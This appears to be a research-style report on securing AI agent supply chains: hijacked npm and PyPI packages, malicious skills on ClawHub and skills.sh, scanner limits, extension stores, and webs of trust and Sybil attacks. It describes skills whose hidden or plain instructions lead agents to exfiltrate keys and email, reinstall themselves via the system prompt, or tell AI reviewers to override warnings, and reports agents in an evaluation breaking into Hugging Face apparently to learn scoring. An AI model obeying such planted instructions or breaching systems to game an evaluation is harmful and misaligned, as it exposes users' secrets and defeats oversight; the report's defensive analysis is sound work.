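In August, attackers took over a maintainer's GitHub account and altered nine packages, according to Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* (2026). Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reports ten malicious versions of a code generator later that month, all with valid provenance. Socket's *Malicious bee-js npm Release and Swarm Desktop Releases Deliver SleepyDuck Ethereum C2* (2026) describes another takeover in November. Including the earlier cases, attackers hijacked genuine publishers in at least seven of the nine months from March to November 2026.

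Nobody has compared these cases with the huge number of legitimate releases in the same months, so they don't give a failure rate. The chance that any one update from an established publisher is malicious is still very small. The cases also aren't evidence that provenance makes a package more dangerous, because attackers go after popular projects, and more of those now use trusted publishing.

### Which checks would have stopped them?

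An agent could refuse a new version that lacks provenance when earlier versions had it. This check needs only a stored record of whether earlier releases had provenance. It would have blocked the Axios attack but not the one on LiteLLM, which adopted trusted publishing only afterward.

Checking the branch named in the attestation would have stopped the Red Hat packages, but not TanStack's or dforge-mcp's, because both of those attestations correctly named the main branch. An independent rebuild might have exposed the malware in TanStack's packages, since the malicious code was in the cache and not in the published source. If attackers change the source itself, as they did at AsyncAPI, a rebuild would reproduce the malware.

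Publishers can make a single stolen account less useful by having a second person review each change, and SLSA's newer rules for source code cover evidence of that review. Many skills and tool servers have only one maintainer, though. npm can now hold each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. BoostSecurity thinks this would have stopped the Red Hat attack, but the setting is optional, and an agent's user can't turn it on for somebody else's project.

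For users, waiting before installing a new version is simpler than any of these checks. The malicious version of dforge-mcp was the latest for 36 minutes, while the malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about two and a half hours and those of Axios for about three. Waiting one day would have avoided all of them, and PyPI suggests three. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations at the time fetched whatever version was newest. People running LiteLLM's official container image, which used a pinned version, were unaffected.

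The pin should be a hash, because a version number doesn't always identify a single file. Until July 2026, someone with a stolen PyPI token could add a new file to a years-old release, and users who had pinned only the version number might have received it. PyPI now rejects additions to releases more than 14 days old. Seth Larson wrote that PyPI knew of no attack that had used this method, apparently because attackers hadn't realised it was possible (quoted in Willison, 2026).

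Provenance is most useful once an attack is under way. When attackers hijacked Ultralytics in 2024, the attestations and Sigstore's log showed that the first malicious versions had come through the project's normal workflow. So investigators looked in the source code and the build process, and they found the tampered cache (PyPI, 2024). In the TanStack case, GitHub had marked both workflow runs that published malware as failed. An automatic alert for packages published during failed runs could have warned the maintainers within minutes, but standard provenance tools don't check whether the run succeeded.

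## How well do marketplaces keep malicious components out?

Certificates and signatures let users check who published a component and whether their copy is genuine. A marketplace can also examine the component itself, which comes closer to showing whether it is safe. It can set conditions for publishers, such as a minimum account age, and review each submission by hand or with a scanner. Some marketplaces award badges for meeting a higher standard, and nearly all remove components after complaints.

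How well these controls work depends partly on where the files are stored. Because ClawHub hosts its skills, it can scan exactly what users will download, block the download and delete the skill. Vercel's skills.sh only links to GitHub, so Vercel can remove a listing, but the files stay online until GitHub or the publisher deletes them. The publisher can also change them after a scan. Neither marketplace controls the web pages and downloads that a skill tells an agent to fetch.

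### ClawHub before and after scanning

ClawHub started with almost no controls beyond requiring a GitHub account at least a week old. OpenSourceMalware, a site that tracks malicious packages, blames one of the first attacks partly on the lack of security review before publication.

Koi counted 2,857 skills in February, found 341 of them malicious, and traced 335 of those to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and the like. At least 29 had names such as "clawhubb" and "cllawhub", to catch people who mistyped the name of ClawHub's command-line tool.

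The malware was in a separate program that the "Prerequisites" section of the skills' documentation told users to install first. Windows users got a password-protected archive, which automatic scanners can't open. Mac users got instructions to copy a command from a web page and paste it into a terminal. The command installed a password stealer that criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. A scan of only the skill's files would have found ordinary-looking instructions and a link.

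Koi sent ClawHub the full list, but some of the skills remained after the clean-up. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a fake command-line tool that ClawHub removed on 3 February, a day after Snyk discovered the campaign. A variant called clawdhub1 stayed up and had nearly 100 installs. Two days later, eight of the 76 malicious skills that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues had confirmed were still available. The names of four of those eight also appear on Koi's list.

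ClawHub then quickly added controls. It let users report skills and hid any with more than three reports. From 7 February it also checked every skill with VirusTotal. If VirusTotal didn't recognise the skill's hash, ClawHub uploaded the whole skill, and a language model examined what the skill did. ClawHub approved skills with a clean result, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. It repeated the scans daily and later added its own scanner, ClawScan.

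Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, examined ClawHub from February to May and found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two of them, published on 17 May, posed as assistants for the trading site TradingView. They used the ClawHavoc trick almost unchanged: a required first step sent the agent to a web page containing a command. ClawHub's automatic audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other. The attackers used a new server and new malware, but Koi had described the same pattern of text three months earlier.

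A skill called omnicogg got past scanners because many of them skip very large files. Its README began with a malicious command, followed by 22 megabytes of filler. The security company JFrog exposed omnicogg in March, but in mid-May it was still available, with a clean result from VirusTotal.

The remaining two skills made money for their publishers without stealing any passwords. One, money-radar, gave advice on financial products, but it fetched a list of about 60 products from its publisher's website and instructed the agent to always use the links that earned the publisher a commission. The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency in its operator's wallet. The operator could buy a new token at the lowest price before giving any to the agents. To catch schemes like these, a reviewer has to ask who profits from the instructions.

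After Unit 42 reported the five skills, OpenClaw deleted them and banned the accounts. Since June, NVIDIA has also helped screen skills on ClawHub. But all the scanning Unit 42 describes examines skills, not publishers, so a banned publisher might be able to return under another account. Unit 42 doesn't report how many skills it checked, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the five it found. Its parent company also sells protection against malicious skills, including products from Koi.

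In a small test, Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, ran NVIDIA's open-source scanner, SkillSpector, on 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files. It reported 276 serious problems. They read all 276 reports and found nothing malicious, and 269 were false alarms. Some of the flagged skills quoted an attack only to tell the agent to ignore it.

They then planted ten malicious skills, and the scanner blocked nine. With only ten attempts, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%. They had switched off the scanner's optional language model, so a marketplace that turned it on might do better.

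### Passed audits on skills.sh

Vercel relies on three outside companies, Gen, Socket and Snyk, to audit the skills listed on skills.sh. According to VPNCentral's *Trail of Bits says AI skill scanners from ClawHub, Cisco, and skills.sh*, Vercel shows the audit results on each skill's page and keeps skills flagged as malicious out of search and its leaderboards.

A pass applies to one version of a skill. The audit page for a skill called *virustotal-automation* (2026), for example, gives a date in February and the hash of one commit. A user who installs the skill months later, after the repository has changed, gets files that the audit didn't cover. A failed audit can also mislead, because a skill can be dangerous without its author being an attacker. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *deobfuscating-powershell-obfuscated-malware* (2026) fails a skill that helps defenders decode disguised malware, because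 the skill runs scripts made from malware samples.

In August 2026 the security company Zenity reported a campaign that exploited the fact that skills can change after an audit. The attackers copied existing skills under similar names and kept the copies harmless while installs accumulated. They then added instructions for the agent to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets and send them out (TechRadar, *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*).

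The skills were on the skills.sh trending list on 11 July, and Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that they were still trending on 1 August. Together they showed more than 1.7 million installs, but someone who installed several of them was counted once for each. Several of the skills showed nearly 300,000 installs each, so if the same people installed all of them, there may have been fewer than 300,000 users.

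Zenity (2026) argues that marketplaces should run skills, not just read them. Its free service, AI Total, gives a skill to a live agent in an isolated environment with fake passwords as bait, and records what the agent does. This can expose a skill that fetches malicious instructions from the web, which a scanner would miss if it read only the skill's files. But the copied skills would have passed this test until the attackers changed them. A marketplace would have to test every new version, and repeat the test whenever a web page the skill uses changed.

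The skills in the TrojanPony campaign, which AIR exposed in November, had malware in their own folders and still passed. They were the "improved" copies of popular skills described earlier, and they worked like the originals but also ran a renamed copy of the updater for Notepad++, a text editor. ThreatRoundup explains that the updater's signature was valid, but that it loads a library file from its own folder, where the attackers had put a malicious one. That library set Microsoft's antivirus program to ignore certain folders, then installed a trojan that could download a password stealer.

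Zahn's *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* reports that on 29 November, three days after AIR's report, skills.sh still listed one of the copies with passes from all three auditors. By then the attacker's GitHub account no longer existed. Because skills.sh only links to GitHub, its install command should have found nothing, unless someone had registered the abandoned name. But forks of the malicious repositories were still online.

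IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026) adds that nobody had submitted the malicious files to VirusTotal. A scanner that looks up hashes recognises only files that someone has already examined, so it would have missed these. Most skills consist of text and short scripts, so a marketplace might have stopped the files with a simpler rule, such as holding any skill that contains a Windows program until a person has looked at it.

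### Why scanners miss written instructions

Antivirus engines look for code that resembles known malware or does suspicious things. A skill may not need code to cause harm, because the agent follows written instructions. In February 2026, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* reported hundreds of malicious OpenClaw skills, including one that no antivirus engine flagged because the harm was in its instructions. ESET points out that only a few engines in VirusTotal can analyse skills.

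By October VirusTotal had analysed 35,878 skills and judged 6,637 malicious. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reports that 62% of the malicious skills, about 4,100, contained no malicious code. The malicious share, 18.5%, is far above ESET's 0.33%, but is probably a poor guide to marketplaces as a whole, because VirusTotal counted the skills that people and companies had sent it.

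One of the skills helps an agent send sales emails. Its last line is an instruction to send a hidden copy of every message, along with a spreadsheet of research, to an outside address. The postmark-mcp tool server used a line of code to steal email this way, but here the attacker needed only a sentence. An honest company might write almost the same sentence to archive its own mail. Whether the instruction is malicious depends on who owns the address, which no one can determine from the file.

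VirusTotal uses a language model, which can interpret such a sentence, but attackers can also write instructions to the model. A skill called agent-hardening, described as checking an agent's memory for hidden text, contained hidden text itself. It ended with a note telling automatic reviewers that an audit had found the skill safe and that they should override any warning.

Attackers seldom bother to hide their instructions. VirusTotal found that 90 of the 6,637 malicious skills did so, or 1.4%, and regards this as a minimum:

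| Method | Skills | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 56 | Between 78 and 825 empty lines push the instruction below what looks like the end of the file |
| HTML comments | 28 | GitHub and marketplace pages don't display the comment, but the agent reads it |
| Invisible characters | 6 | The instruction is written in characters that most editors don't show, or such characters break up words that scanners search for |

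Marketplaces can easily defeat all of these by removing invisible characters and long runs of blank lines before a scan, and by showing people the raw file. In the other malicious skills, the instruction or code was visible. A person who read the whole file could have noticed it, though a line about a "verification step" can easily seem routine.

Reviewing only the skills that a scanner flags would take much less work than reviewing them all. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend that marketplaces hold any skill in which a scanner finds a critical problem until a person has reviewed it. Their scanner found critical problems in 534 of 3,984 skills. At ten minutes per skill, one person could review those in 89 hours, compared with 664 hours for all of them.

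It is less clear how many malicious skills this would stop. The team reports that its critical-level detectors caught 90% to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills, but a high rate was almost guaranteed because the team had found those skills by reviewing what the scanner flagged.

### The longer record of extension stores

Browsers and code editors have had the same problem for longer. Their extensions are small programs written by outside developers that can often read whatever the user is working on, and most update automatically.

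A marketplace may require little of a publisher before giving it a verified badge. In 2024, researchers published a copy of Dracula Official, a popular colour theme for Visual Studio Code, under the name Darcula Official. Microsoft marked them as a verified publisher because they could prove that they controlled a matching web domain, which they had registered themselves. The copy sent information about the user's computer to the researchers, and more than 100 organisations installed it. Microsoft now gives the badge only to publishers who have had both an extension in the marketplace and their domain for at least six months.

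Patient attackers can meet a condition like that. In December 2025, Koi described a group it called ShadyPanda, whose extensions for Chrome and Edge had reached 4.3 million users over seven years. One of them, Clean Master, had more than 200,000 users and carried Google's "Featured" and "Verified" badges. Google staff review an extension by hand before it gets the "Featured" badge.

Some of the group's extensions behaved well for about five years. In mid-2024 the group sent out an update that made five of them, with some 300,000 users, check a server every hour for new code to run. Browsers installed the update automatically. Google's reviewers may have been right about the version they saw, but the badge stayed on later versions that behaved very differently.

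Stores have also been slow to find malware. Sheryl Hsu, Manda Tran and Aurore Fass (2024) found that the malware-containing extensions that had disappeared from the Chrome Web Store had been available for 380 days on average. Some may have turned malicious late in that period, as Clean Master did, so the malware itself was probably available for less time. Google responded that less than 1% of all installs from its store in 2024 had included malware.

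### How quickly do malicious components disappear?

For agent components there are only scattered cases. The removal times below start from different events, so they aren't directly comparable.

| Component | Time available | Counted from |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious LiteLLM versions on PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | Publication |
| Fake command-line tool on ClawHub | About a day | Snyk's discovery |
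| Fake ponytail skill on skills.sh | At least three days | AIR's report |
| Copied skills on skills.sh | At least three weeks | First known appearance on the trending list |
| omnicogg on ClawHub | At least six weeks | JFrog's public warning |
| Malicious Chrome extensions | 380 days on average | Publication in the store |

The failures involving the fake ponytail skill and omnicogg are the hardest to excuse, because security companies had already exposed both publicly. To act on such reports, a marketplace needs someone to read them and a way to find every copy, not a better scanner. Removal is harder when a marketplace links to skills hosted elsewhere. Removing the skills that Zenity reported required action by both Vercel and Microsoft, presumably because Microsoft owns GitHub.

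Even quickly removing a malicious skill from a marketplace doesn't help people who have already installed it. TechRadar notes that they have to delete the copies on their own computers. That may not be easy, since Zenity found one skill that contained instructions for the agent to change its system prompt so that the agent would reinstall the skill if anyone deleted it.

Extension stores deal better with malicious components that users have already installed. When Microsoft confirms that a Visual Studio Code extension is malicious, it adds the extension to a block list, and the editor uninstalls it automatically. Google can disable a malicious extension in users' browsers. An agent could likewise compare its installed components with a list of removed ones each time it starts. Koi offers a skill called Clawdex that does this for ClawHub, but users have to find and trust that skill too, and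 Koi's researchers found fake security scanners among the malicious skills on ClawHub.

### Has scanning made the marketplaces safer?

The measured rates have fallen. Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks, and Koi's first check of ClawHub found that 11.9% of skills were malicious. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills and ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700, a rate of 7.7%. About 6% of the skills added between Koi's two counts were malicious. The share ESET measured also fell during the spring.

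Scanning may have contributed to the drop in the malicious share, but so did the arrival of many thousands of legitimate skills. The number of malicious skills went up in both Koi's counts and ESET's. ClawHavoc was also a burst of activity, apparently by one group, and the share would probably have dropped when that group slowed down, whatever ClawHub did. The attacks didn't stop. Pogorelec (2026) was still reporting hundreds of malicious skills that November in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*.

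Published failures also make the controls look worse than they are. Researchers can count the skills that got through, but they can't see most of the ones that ClawHub blocked at submission, and nobody can count the attackers who didn't try. There is no similar marketplace without scanning to compare ClawHub with. The best evidence in ClawHub's favour is that it removed 68 of the 76 skills in Snyk's sample by 5 February, and that Unit 42 later reported only five unblocked skills, some of which used new tricks to avoid detection. The two TradingView skills are strong evidence against it, because a search for the wording used in ClawHavoc would probably have caught them.

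A listing on a scanned marketplace is therefore some evidence that a component is safe, since the crudest attacks are less likely to survive there. How much it lowers the risk is unknown. The evidence is much weaker if the publisher can change the component after the scan, as on skills.sh, or if the component depends on outside pages.

### When someone breaks into the marketplace

A marketplace that hosts files is also a valuable target, because someone who can change those files can attack the users of honest publishers without breaking into the publishers' accounts.

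In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour in August and found that about 700 of them had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. They wouldn't have needed to change anyone's model for that, but this doesn't prove that every hosted file stayed the same, so anyone who depends on one has reason to check it.

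To check whether an intruder changed a file, the user needs a record from before the break-in. A hash the user saved earlier would reveal a change, and so would a signature made with a key the publisher keeps elsewhere. A hash displayed next to the file on Hugging Face isn't enough, because an intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the hash. Programs that request a model only by its author and name have nothing to compare it with.

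Flaws in a marketplace's own software can be just as serious. In 2025 Koi found one in Open VSX, the extension catalogue that Cursor and several other code editors use. Every night an automatic job built and published new versions of extensions. Code from any of those extensions could read the job's secret token, which would have let an attacker publish a malicious update to every extension in the catalogue. The maintainers fixed the flaw before Koi made it public.

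*Vercel’s Security Incident and a Skills.sh Vulnerability*, by the developer cjlludwig, describes a major security lapse at Vercel and a separate bug in its software for installing skills. Skills.sh only links to files, so an intruder there couldn't alter a publisher's repository but might be able to point a trusted listing at a different repository.

Marketplaces could limit the damage by recording the hash of every version in a public log that someone else runs, much as Go does for its packages. Agents that checked the log would refuse any file that an intruder had replaced.

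## Can people and agents vouch for publishers without a central authority?

A break-in at a marketplace or a certificate authority can harm everyone who relies on it. A web of trust, such as the one PGP's users have been building since the 1990s, has no such central point of failure. Its basic difficulty is that vouches are very easy to produce, and newer systems, including some for AI agents, have the same problem.

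### How PGP decides whether a key is genuine

Suppose Alice wants to write to Frank, whom she has never met. She finds a key online with his name on it, but anyone could have posted it. PGP therefore checks who has signed the key.

The Linux Foundation's *PGP Web of Trust* explains that PGP separates a key's validity from trust in its owner. Validity is how sure a user can be that the key belongs to the person it names, and the software calculates it. Owner trust is how far the user relies on that person to check other people's keys, and the user has to set it manually. For example, a user may be certain that a key is her brother's but also know that he signs other people's keys without checking them.

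A key becomes valid if Alice has signed it herself, or if one person she trusts fully or three people she trusts marginally have signed it. The signers' own keys must be valid too. GnuPG, the most widely used free version, also allows at most five steps in the chain of signatures from Alice to the new key.

Say Alice has met Bob, Carol, Dan and Erin and signed their keys. She trusts Bob fully and the others marginally.

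| Key | Signed by | Does Alice's software accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Frank's | Carol and Dan | No, it needs one more marginal signature |
| Frank's, a week later | Carol, Dan and Erin | Yes |
| Grace's | Bob | Yes |
| Henry's | Frank and Grace | No, because Alice hasn't given Frank or Grace any owner trust |

Alice's software accepts Frank's and Grace's keys as genuine, but not Henry's, because it has no information about whether Frank and Grace check identities carefully.

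Asking for three signatures protects Alice from one person's mistake. If each marginal signer accepts a false identity 10% of the time (an invented figure) and they err independently, all three will be wrong only 0.1% of the time. But if Carol, Dan and Erin all looked at the same forged passport at the same party, the chance that all three are wrong could be close to 10%.

*Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) proves a limit on how well any rule for counting signatures can resist attack. In a network where every key has d signers, an attacker who steals the private keys of all d people who signed a given key can replace it with a false one, and the resulting network looks exactly like the original. An attacker who tricks people instead may need to fool as many as d² of them, if they can be fooled only into trusting a bad introducer and not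 into signing the false key directly. With three signers per key, that means three thefts or up to nine deceptions. Many PGP keys in the 1990s had only one signature.

### Why counting vouches fails

An attacker can also create fake members to vouch for a publisher. Douceur (2002), in *The Sybil Attack*, showed that a system without a central authority can do little to prevent this. Suppose such a system accepts any newcomer with vouches from three existing members. An attacker who gets three accounts accepted can then use them to admit as many more as he likes.

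One possible defence against false identities is to make every newcomer prove that they have their own computer, for instance by solving a hard puzzle. Douceur found that an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as ten members. He also found that unless everyone takes the test at the same moment, one computer can take it repeatedly under different names. He concluded that only a central authority can rule out false identities in a large network.

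PGP partly avoids the problem because Alice chooses her introducers. An attacker can create a million keys that all sign one another, but their signatures have no effect for Alice until she gives some of those keys owner trust.

Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman showed in 2005 why that choice matters. They treated a reputation system as a function that takes a network of vouches and gives each member a score. In a symmetric system, as Traupman explains, reputations depend only on the pattern of links, so relabelling the members doesn't change them. Cheng and Friedman proved that no useful symmetric system can fully resist false identities, because an attacker can copy the whole network using fake accounts. If the most respected member scores 95, the attacker's copy of her account has the same pattern of links and must also score 95.

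An asymmetric system measures trust from a fixed starting point, such as Alice's own account. The attacker's copy gets no score if nobody Alice trusts has vouched for anyone in it. Cheng and Friedman proved that some of these systems resist false identities if longer chains never add trust and splitting one account into several doesn't help. Researchers still disagree about exactly which systems can resist them. Sven Seuken and David Parkes proved in 2011 that reputation systems with three particular properties can't prevent the most profitable Sybil attacks, but Stannat, Ileri and colleagues showed that the result no longer holds under stricter definitions of what the attacker gains.

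GitHub stars are a symmetric system in practice, since a star from an account created yesterday adds as much to the count as one from a famous developer. In 2023 the software company Dagster bought stars from two sellers, paying one about 6 US cents per star and the other about 85 euro cents. At the lower price, the 63 stars on the fake skill collection in the FakeGit campaign would have cost about $4.

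Hao He and colleagues searched GitHub's records from 2019 to 2024 for accounts that had done almost nothing besides star repositories, or that had starred the same repositories at about the same time. They found around six million suspected fake stars. Buyers used most of them to promote short-lived repositories that spread malware. Some ordinary projects seem to have bought stars too, but the bought stars attracted genuine ones for less than two months. The researchers inferred which stars were fake from the accounts' behaviour, so some of the suspected accounts may belong to real people who use GitHub in unusual ways.

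### Trust as a flow

Raph Levien thought pessimism like Douceur's went too far. In *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics* (2004), he concedes that a system can't keep out every false account but argues that it can strictly limit their number. He built such a limit into Advogato, a website for free-software developers that opened in November 1999.

Advogato models trust as a flow from a few founding members, called the seed. Each member can receive only a limited amount of trust, called their capacity, and this limit is lower the further they are from the seed. An accepted member keeps one unit and can pass the rest to the people they vouch for, so a member with capacity 9 can pass on up to eight. The software finds the largest total flow the network allows and accepts every account that receives a unit.

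Now suppose an attacker misleads three honest members, each with capacity 4, into vouching for his accounts. Each can pass on at most three units, so no more than 3 × (4 − 1) = 9 units can reach him. Every account he gets accepted uses up one unit. He can therefore have nine accounts accepted at most, whether he has created ten or ten million. This agrees with the general formula that Ruderman (2004), in *A comparison of two trust metrics*, takes from Levien's work:

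bad accounts accepted ≤ sum of (capacity − 1) over all misled members

The formula has to use the capacities after the attack, and Ruderman noticed that an attacker can raise them. In his example, the attacker misleads one member near the seed, with capacity 400, and 400 distant members, each with capacity 1. Those capacities would limit the attacker to 399 bad accounts. The member near the seed then vouches for one of the attacker's accounts, which vouches for all 400 distant members. This brings them much closer to the seed and raises each one's capacity to 25, so the limit becomes 399 + 400 × 24, or 9,999 bad accounts.

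So the answer of nine is correct only if the three members still have capacity 4 after the attacker has added all his links. In a comment on Ruderman's *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant*, a reader objected that an attacker might be able to win vouches only for his own accounts. Ruderman replied that this is enough, because one of those accounts can do the rest, and the reader agreed. Ruderman preferred PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. It limits the attacker's total score to a multiple of the score that the misled pages had before the attack.

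Advogato seems to have worked reasonably well. Levien reports over 1,000 active accounts after about 18 months and very little spam. In a later chapter, also called *Attack-Resistant Trust Metrics*, Levien (2009) concludes that the system met its goals, though he warns that the theory's assumptions have to match how people use the site.

Someone other than Richard Stallman, the founder of the free-software movement, registered the name "rms", the initials by which programmers know him. By December 2004, 288 members had certified this account at the highest level, and only three accounts had more such certificates. One member certified it while fairly sure that it wasn't Stallman's, because he felt that Stallman deserved the credit. The mathematics limits how much damage misled members can do, but it can't make them check whose account they are certifying, and this account's name misled hundreds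 of them.

### When the vouches themselves become the weapon

PGP users published their signatures through key servers, which copied everything to one another. Anyone could add a signature to anyone else's key, and the servers never deleted one. According to Hansen, who maintained GnuPG's list of common questions, unknown attackers flooded his key and that of another developer, Daniel Kahn Gillmor, with signatures in the last week of June 2019. By 30 June, Hansen knew of three affected keys, including his own, which had nearly 150,000 signatures. Sophos' *OpenPGP experts targeted by long feared poisoning attack* (2019) quotes him as calling GnuPG "completely unusable" when it handles such a key.

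This attack made genuine keys impossible to use, but it didn't lead anyone to accept a false one. Better software could handle the flooded keys. Neal (2019), a developer of the alternative program Sequoia, used it to import Hansen's key in 5.1 seconds. But GnuPG's developers made their program ignore other people's signatures on keys from key servers by default. That stopped the flooding, but it also cut most users off from the vouches that a web of trust needs.

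PyPI, the Python package registry, used to let publishers upload a PGP signature with each package. In May 2023 William Woodruff examined about 50,000 signatures from the previous three years, made with 1,069 different keys. Around 30% of the keys weren't on the major key servers, and only 36% of all the keys could be used for a meaningful check. PyPI stopped accepting PGP signatures that month. Its standard installer had never checked the signatures, so publishers had little reason to notice that a key had expired or gone missing.

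PGP vouching has lasted longer in Debian, a volunteer project that makes a version of Linux. New Debian developers have long had to get their keys signed by existing ones, often in person. It helps that the project has a modest number of developers who meet at conferences, and that Debian's tools reject packages without an approved signature. But Debian also keeps an official list of approved keys, so it is partly a central authority.

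The xz backdoor is harder to blame on poor tools. Someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful improvements to the xz compression program in late 2021. Its only maintainer, Lasse Collin, was overworked. In 2022 several accounts with almost no other history complained about his slow progress and urged him to share control. Collin gave Jia Tan more and more responsibility, and in February 2024 Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have let an attacker into many Linux servers.

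Any web of trust would probably have accepted Jia Tan. Collin and anyone else who had seen his two years of competent work had good reason to vouch for him. Capacity limits wouldn't have helped either, since the attacker needed only one trusted account. The accounts that complained were probably Sybils, but they applied pressure and didn't formally vouch for anyone. Requiring a meeting in person might have deterred the attacker, although a government could supply a convincing passport.

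The attack took over two years, which few criminals would spend on a single skill. But a publisher of agent components can earn a reputation much faster. The postmark-mcp server apparently became malicious after two days and fifteen good releases. If users treat a good record as a reason to trust a publisher, the time it takes to build that record should depend on what the publisher could steal.

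### Vouching for code instead of people

Part of the xz backdoor was only in the release, so a reviewer who had compared the release with the public source code might have noticed a difference. Two tools for the programming language Rust let people share this kind of review. With one of them, cargo-crev, a reviewer reads a specific version of a package, rates it and signs the result. Other users choose which reviewers to trust, and the tool can also extend that trust to the people those reviewers trust, much as PGP does.

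Mozilla's cargo-vet, released in 2022, is less ambitious. A project keeps a list of the package versions its developers have reviewed and can import lists from organisations it trusts, such as Google. An import includes only the organisation's own published audits, not those it has imported from others. Reviewers can also check just the changes between two versions. To ease adoption, cargo-vet exempts every package a project already uses. This is again trust on first use, although the developers can review the exempted packages later.

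This approach would suit skills, since most are short. One person would need years to read all the skills that Liu and colleagues collected, but 1,000 reviewers could split the work and finish in about 16 hours each. Having three people read each skill would triple the hours. Persuading reviewers to do this, and to repeat it for updates, would be the hard part.

Other developers have returned to vouching for people. Mitchell Hashimoto, who co-founded the software company HashiCorp, released Vouch in February 2026 because AI tools had made it easy to send open-source projects plausible but useless contributions. A project that uses Vouch keeps a text file of people its maintainers have vouched for or denounced, and can refuse contributions from anyone they haven't vouched for. It can also use other projects' lists. Vouch controls who may contribute, so it doesn't directly help someone who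 wants to install a skill. But it might have stopped the strangers who started the TanStack attack by proposing a change to the project's code, if the project had also kept its workflows from running for people without a vouch.

Erik Marks, who writes as rekmarks, has a proposal that applies more closely to agent components. He worked on Snaps, the plugin system of the cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask. The Snaps team wanted to let anyone publish a plugin, but didn't want to run an app store. They considered EigenTrust, a 2003 algorithm that combines file-sharers' opinions of one another into one score per person. Marks thinks a single score would have been misleading, because a publisher may deserve trust for one kind of plugin but not another. A plugin that sends price alerts can at worst annoy or deceive the user, while one that manages accounts can lose everything in them.

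His alternative, which he calls a transitive web of trust, has no scores. The wallet would classify each plugin by what it can do. When a user wanted to install one, the wallet would check whether the user, or someone in the user's network, trusted its author for that purpose. The user could limit the answer to "just this once" or to one kind of plugin.

Separating trust by purpose is a clear improvement on PGP and star counts. But as Levien points out in his thesis, if a system accepts anyone a chain of trust can reach, one misled person anywhere in the network can let in any number of bad accounts. If each user trusts 20 others and their circles don't overlap, three steps take in 8,420 people. Marks lets users restrict how far trust extends, and they would probably need to keep it to one or two steps for anything that can access money or passwords.

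The Data Transfer Initiative (DTI), a non-profit that works on moving personal data between online services, would have an organisation do the checking. DTI's *What–or whom–do you trust?* argues that trust usually has to be placed in the company or person legally responsible for an agent, because they set and enforce its policies. DTI's Data Trust Registry verifies a service provider's identity and examines its privacy policy and security credentials. Other services can look up the results automatically.

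DTI's registry is a small central authority, though users could choose among several such registries. It examines more than TRUSTe did when it relied on applicants' own assessments. But DTI built it for data transfers and proposes it only as a starting point for agents. Checking the provider also wouldn't reveal a malicious update from a stolen account.

### A public reputation register for agents

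The largest experiment with open reputation for agents is ERC-8004, a proposed standard for Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are shared databases that no single organisation controls. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026) describes three registers in the standard: one for agents, one for ratings, and one for independent checks on agents' work. Entries can describe tool servers as well as agents, so a user's agent might consult a tool server's ratings before connecting to it.

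Anyone can register an agent or rate one. The register went live in January 2026. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May, a total of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings. The separate register of independent checks wasn't yet in use.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
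| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and at least one listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as likely Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing the flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

So only about 7% of the registered agents offered anything another agent could use. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites a separate study by Mafrur and Khusumanegara that also found many registrations and little activity.

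To find likely Sybils, Xiong and colleagues looked for reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source. A shared source isn't proof, because honest strangers may have withdrawn their first funds from the same exchange. But the largest groups also moved from agent to agent, giving the same few scores with the same labels, which looks much more like software than independent customers.

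Faking a reputation is easy because the standard only forbids an account from rating an agent it owns or operates, so an owner can rate their own agent from a new account. Reviewers don't have to show that they ever used the agent, and at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain had no evidence of a payment or a task.

The ratings are also hard to combine. Some reviewers use a scale of 0 to 5, others 0 to 100, and some enter an agent's revenue in dollars. The register accepts enormous positive or negative numbers. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, someone who wants to change the average to t can do it with a single rating:

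v = (n + 1) × t − n × m

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings and an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring that average down to zero.

Capping ratings at 100 makes this harder, but it is still very cheap. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 would need ten more ratings of 100 to reach an average of 90, which would cost less than three cents on Base. Most agents need fewer, and the median agent could pass 90 with one. Agents on Base that had received payments had a median income of only $0.70, so there was little to steal, but that is still 259 times the cost of a fake rating.

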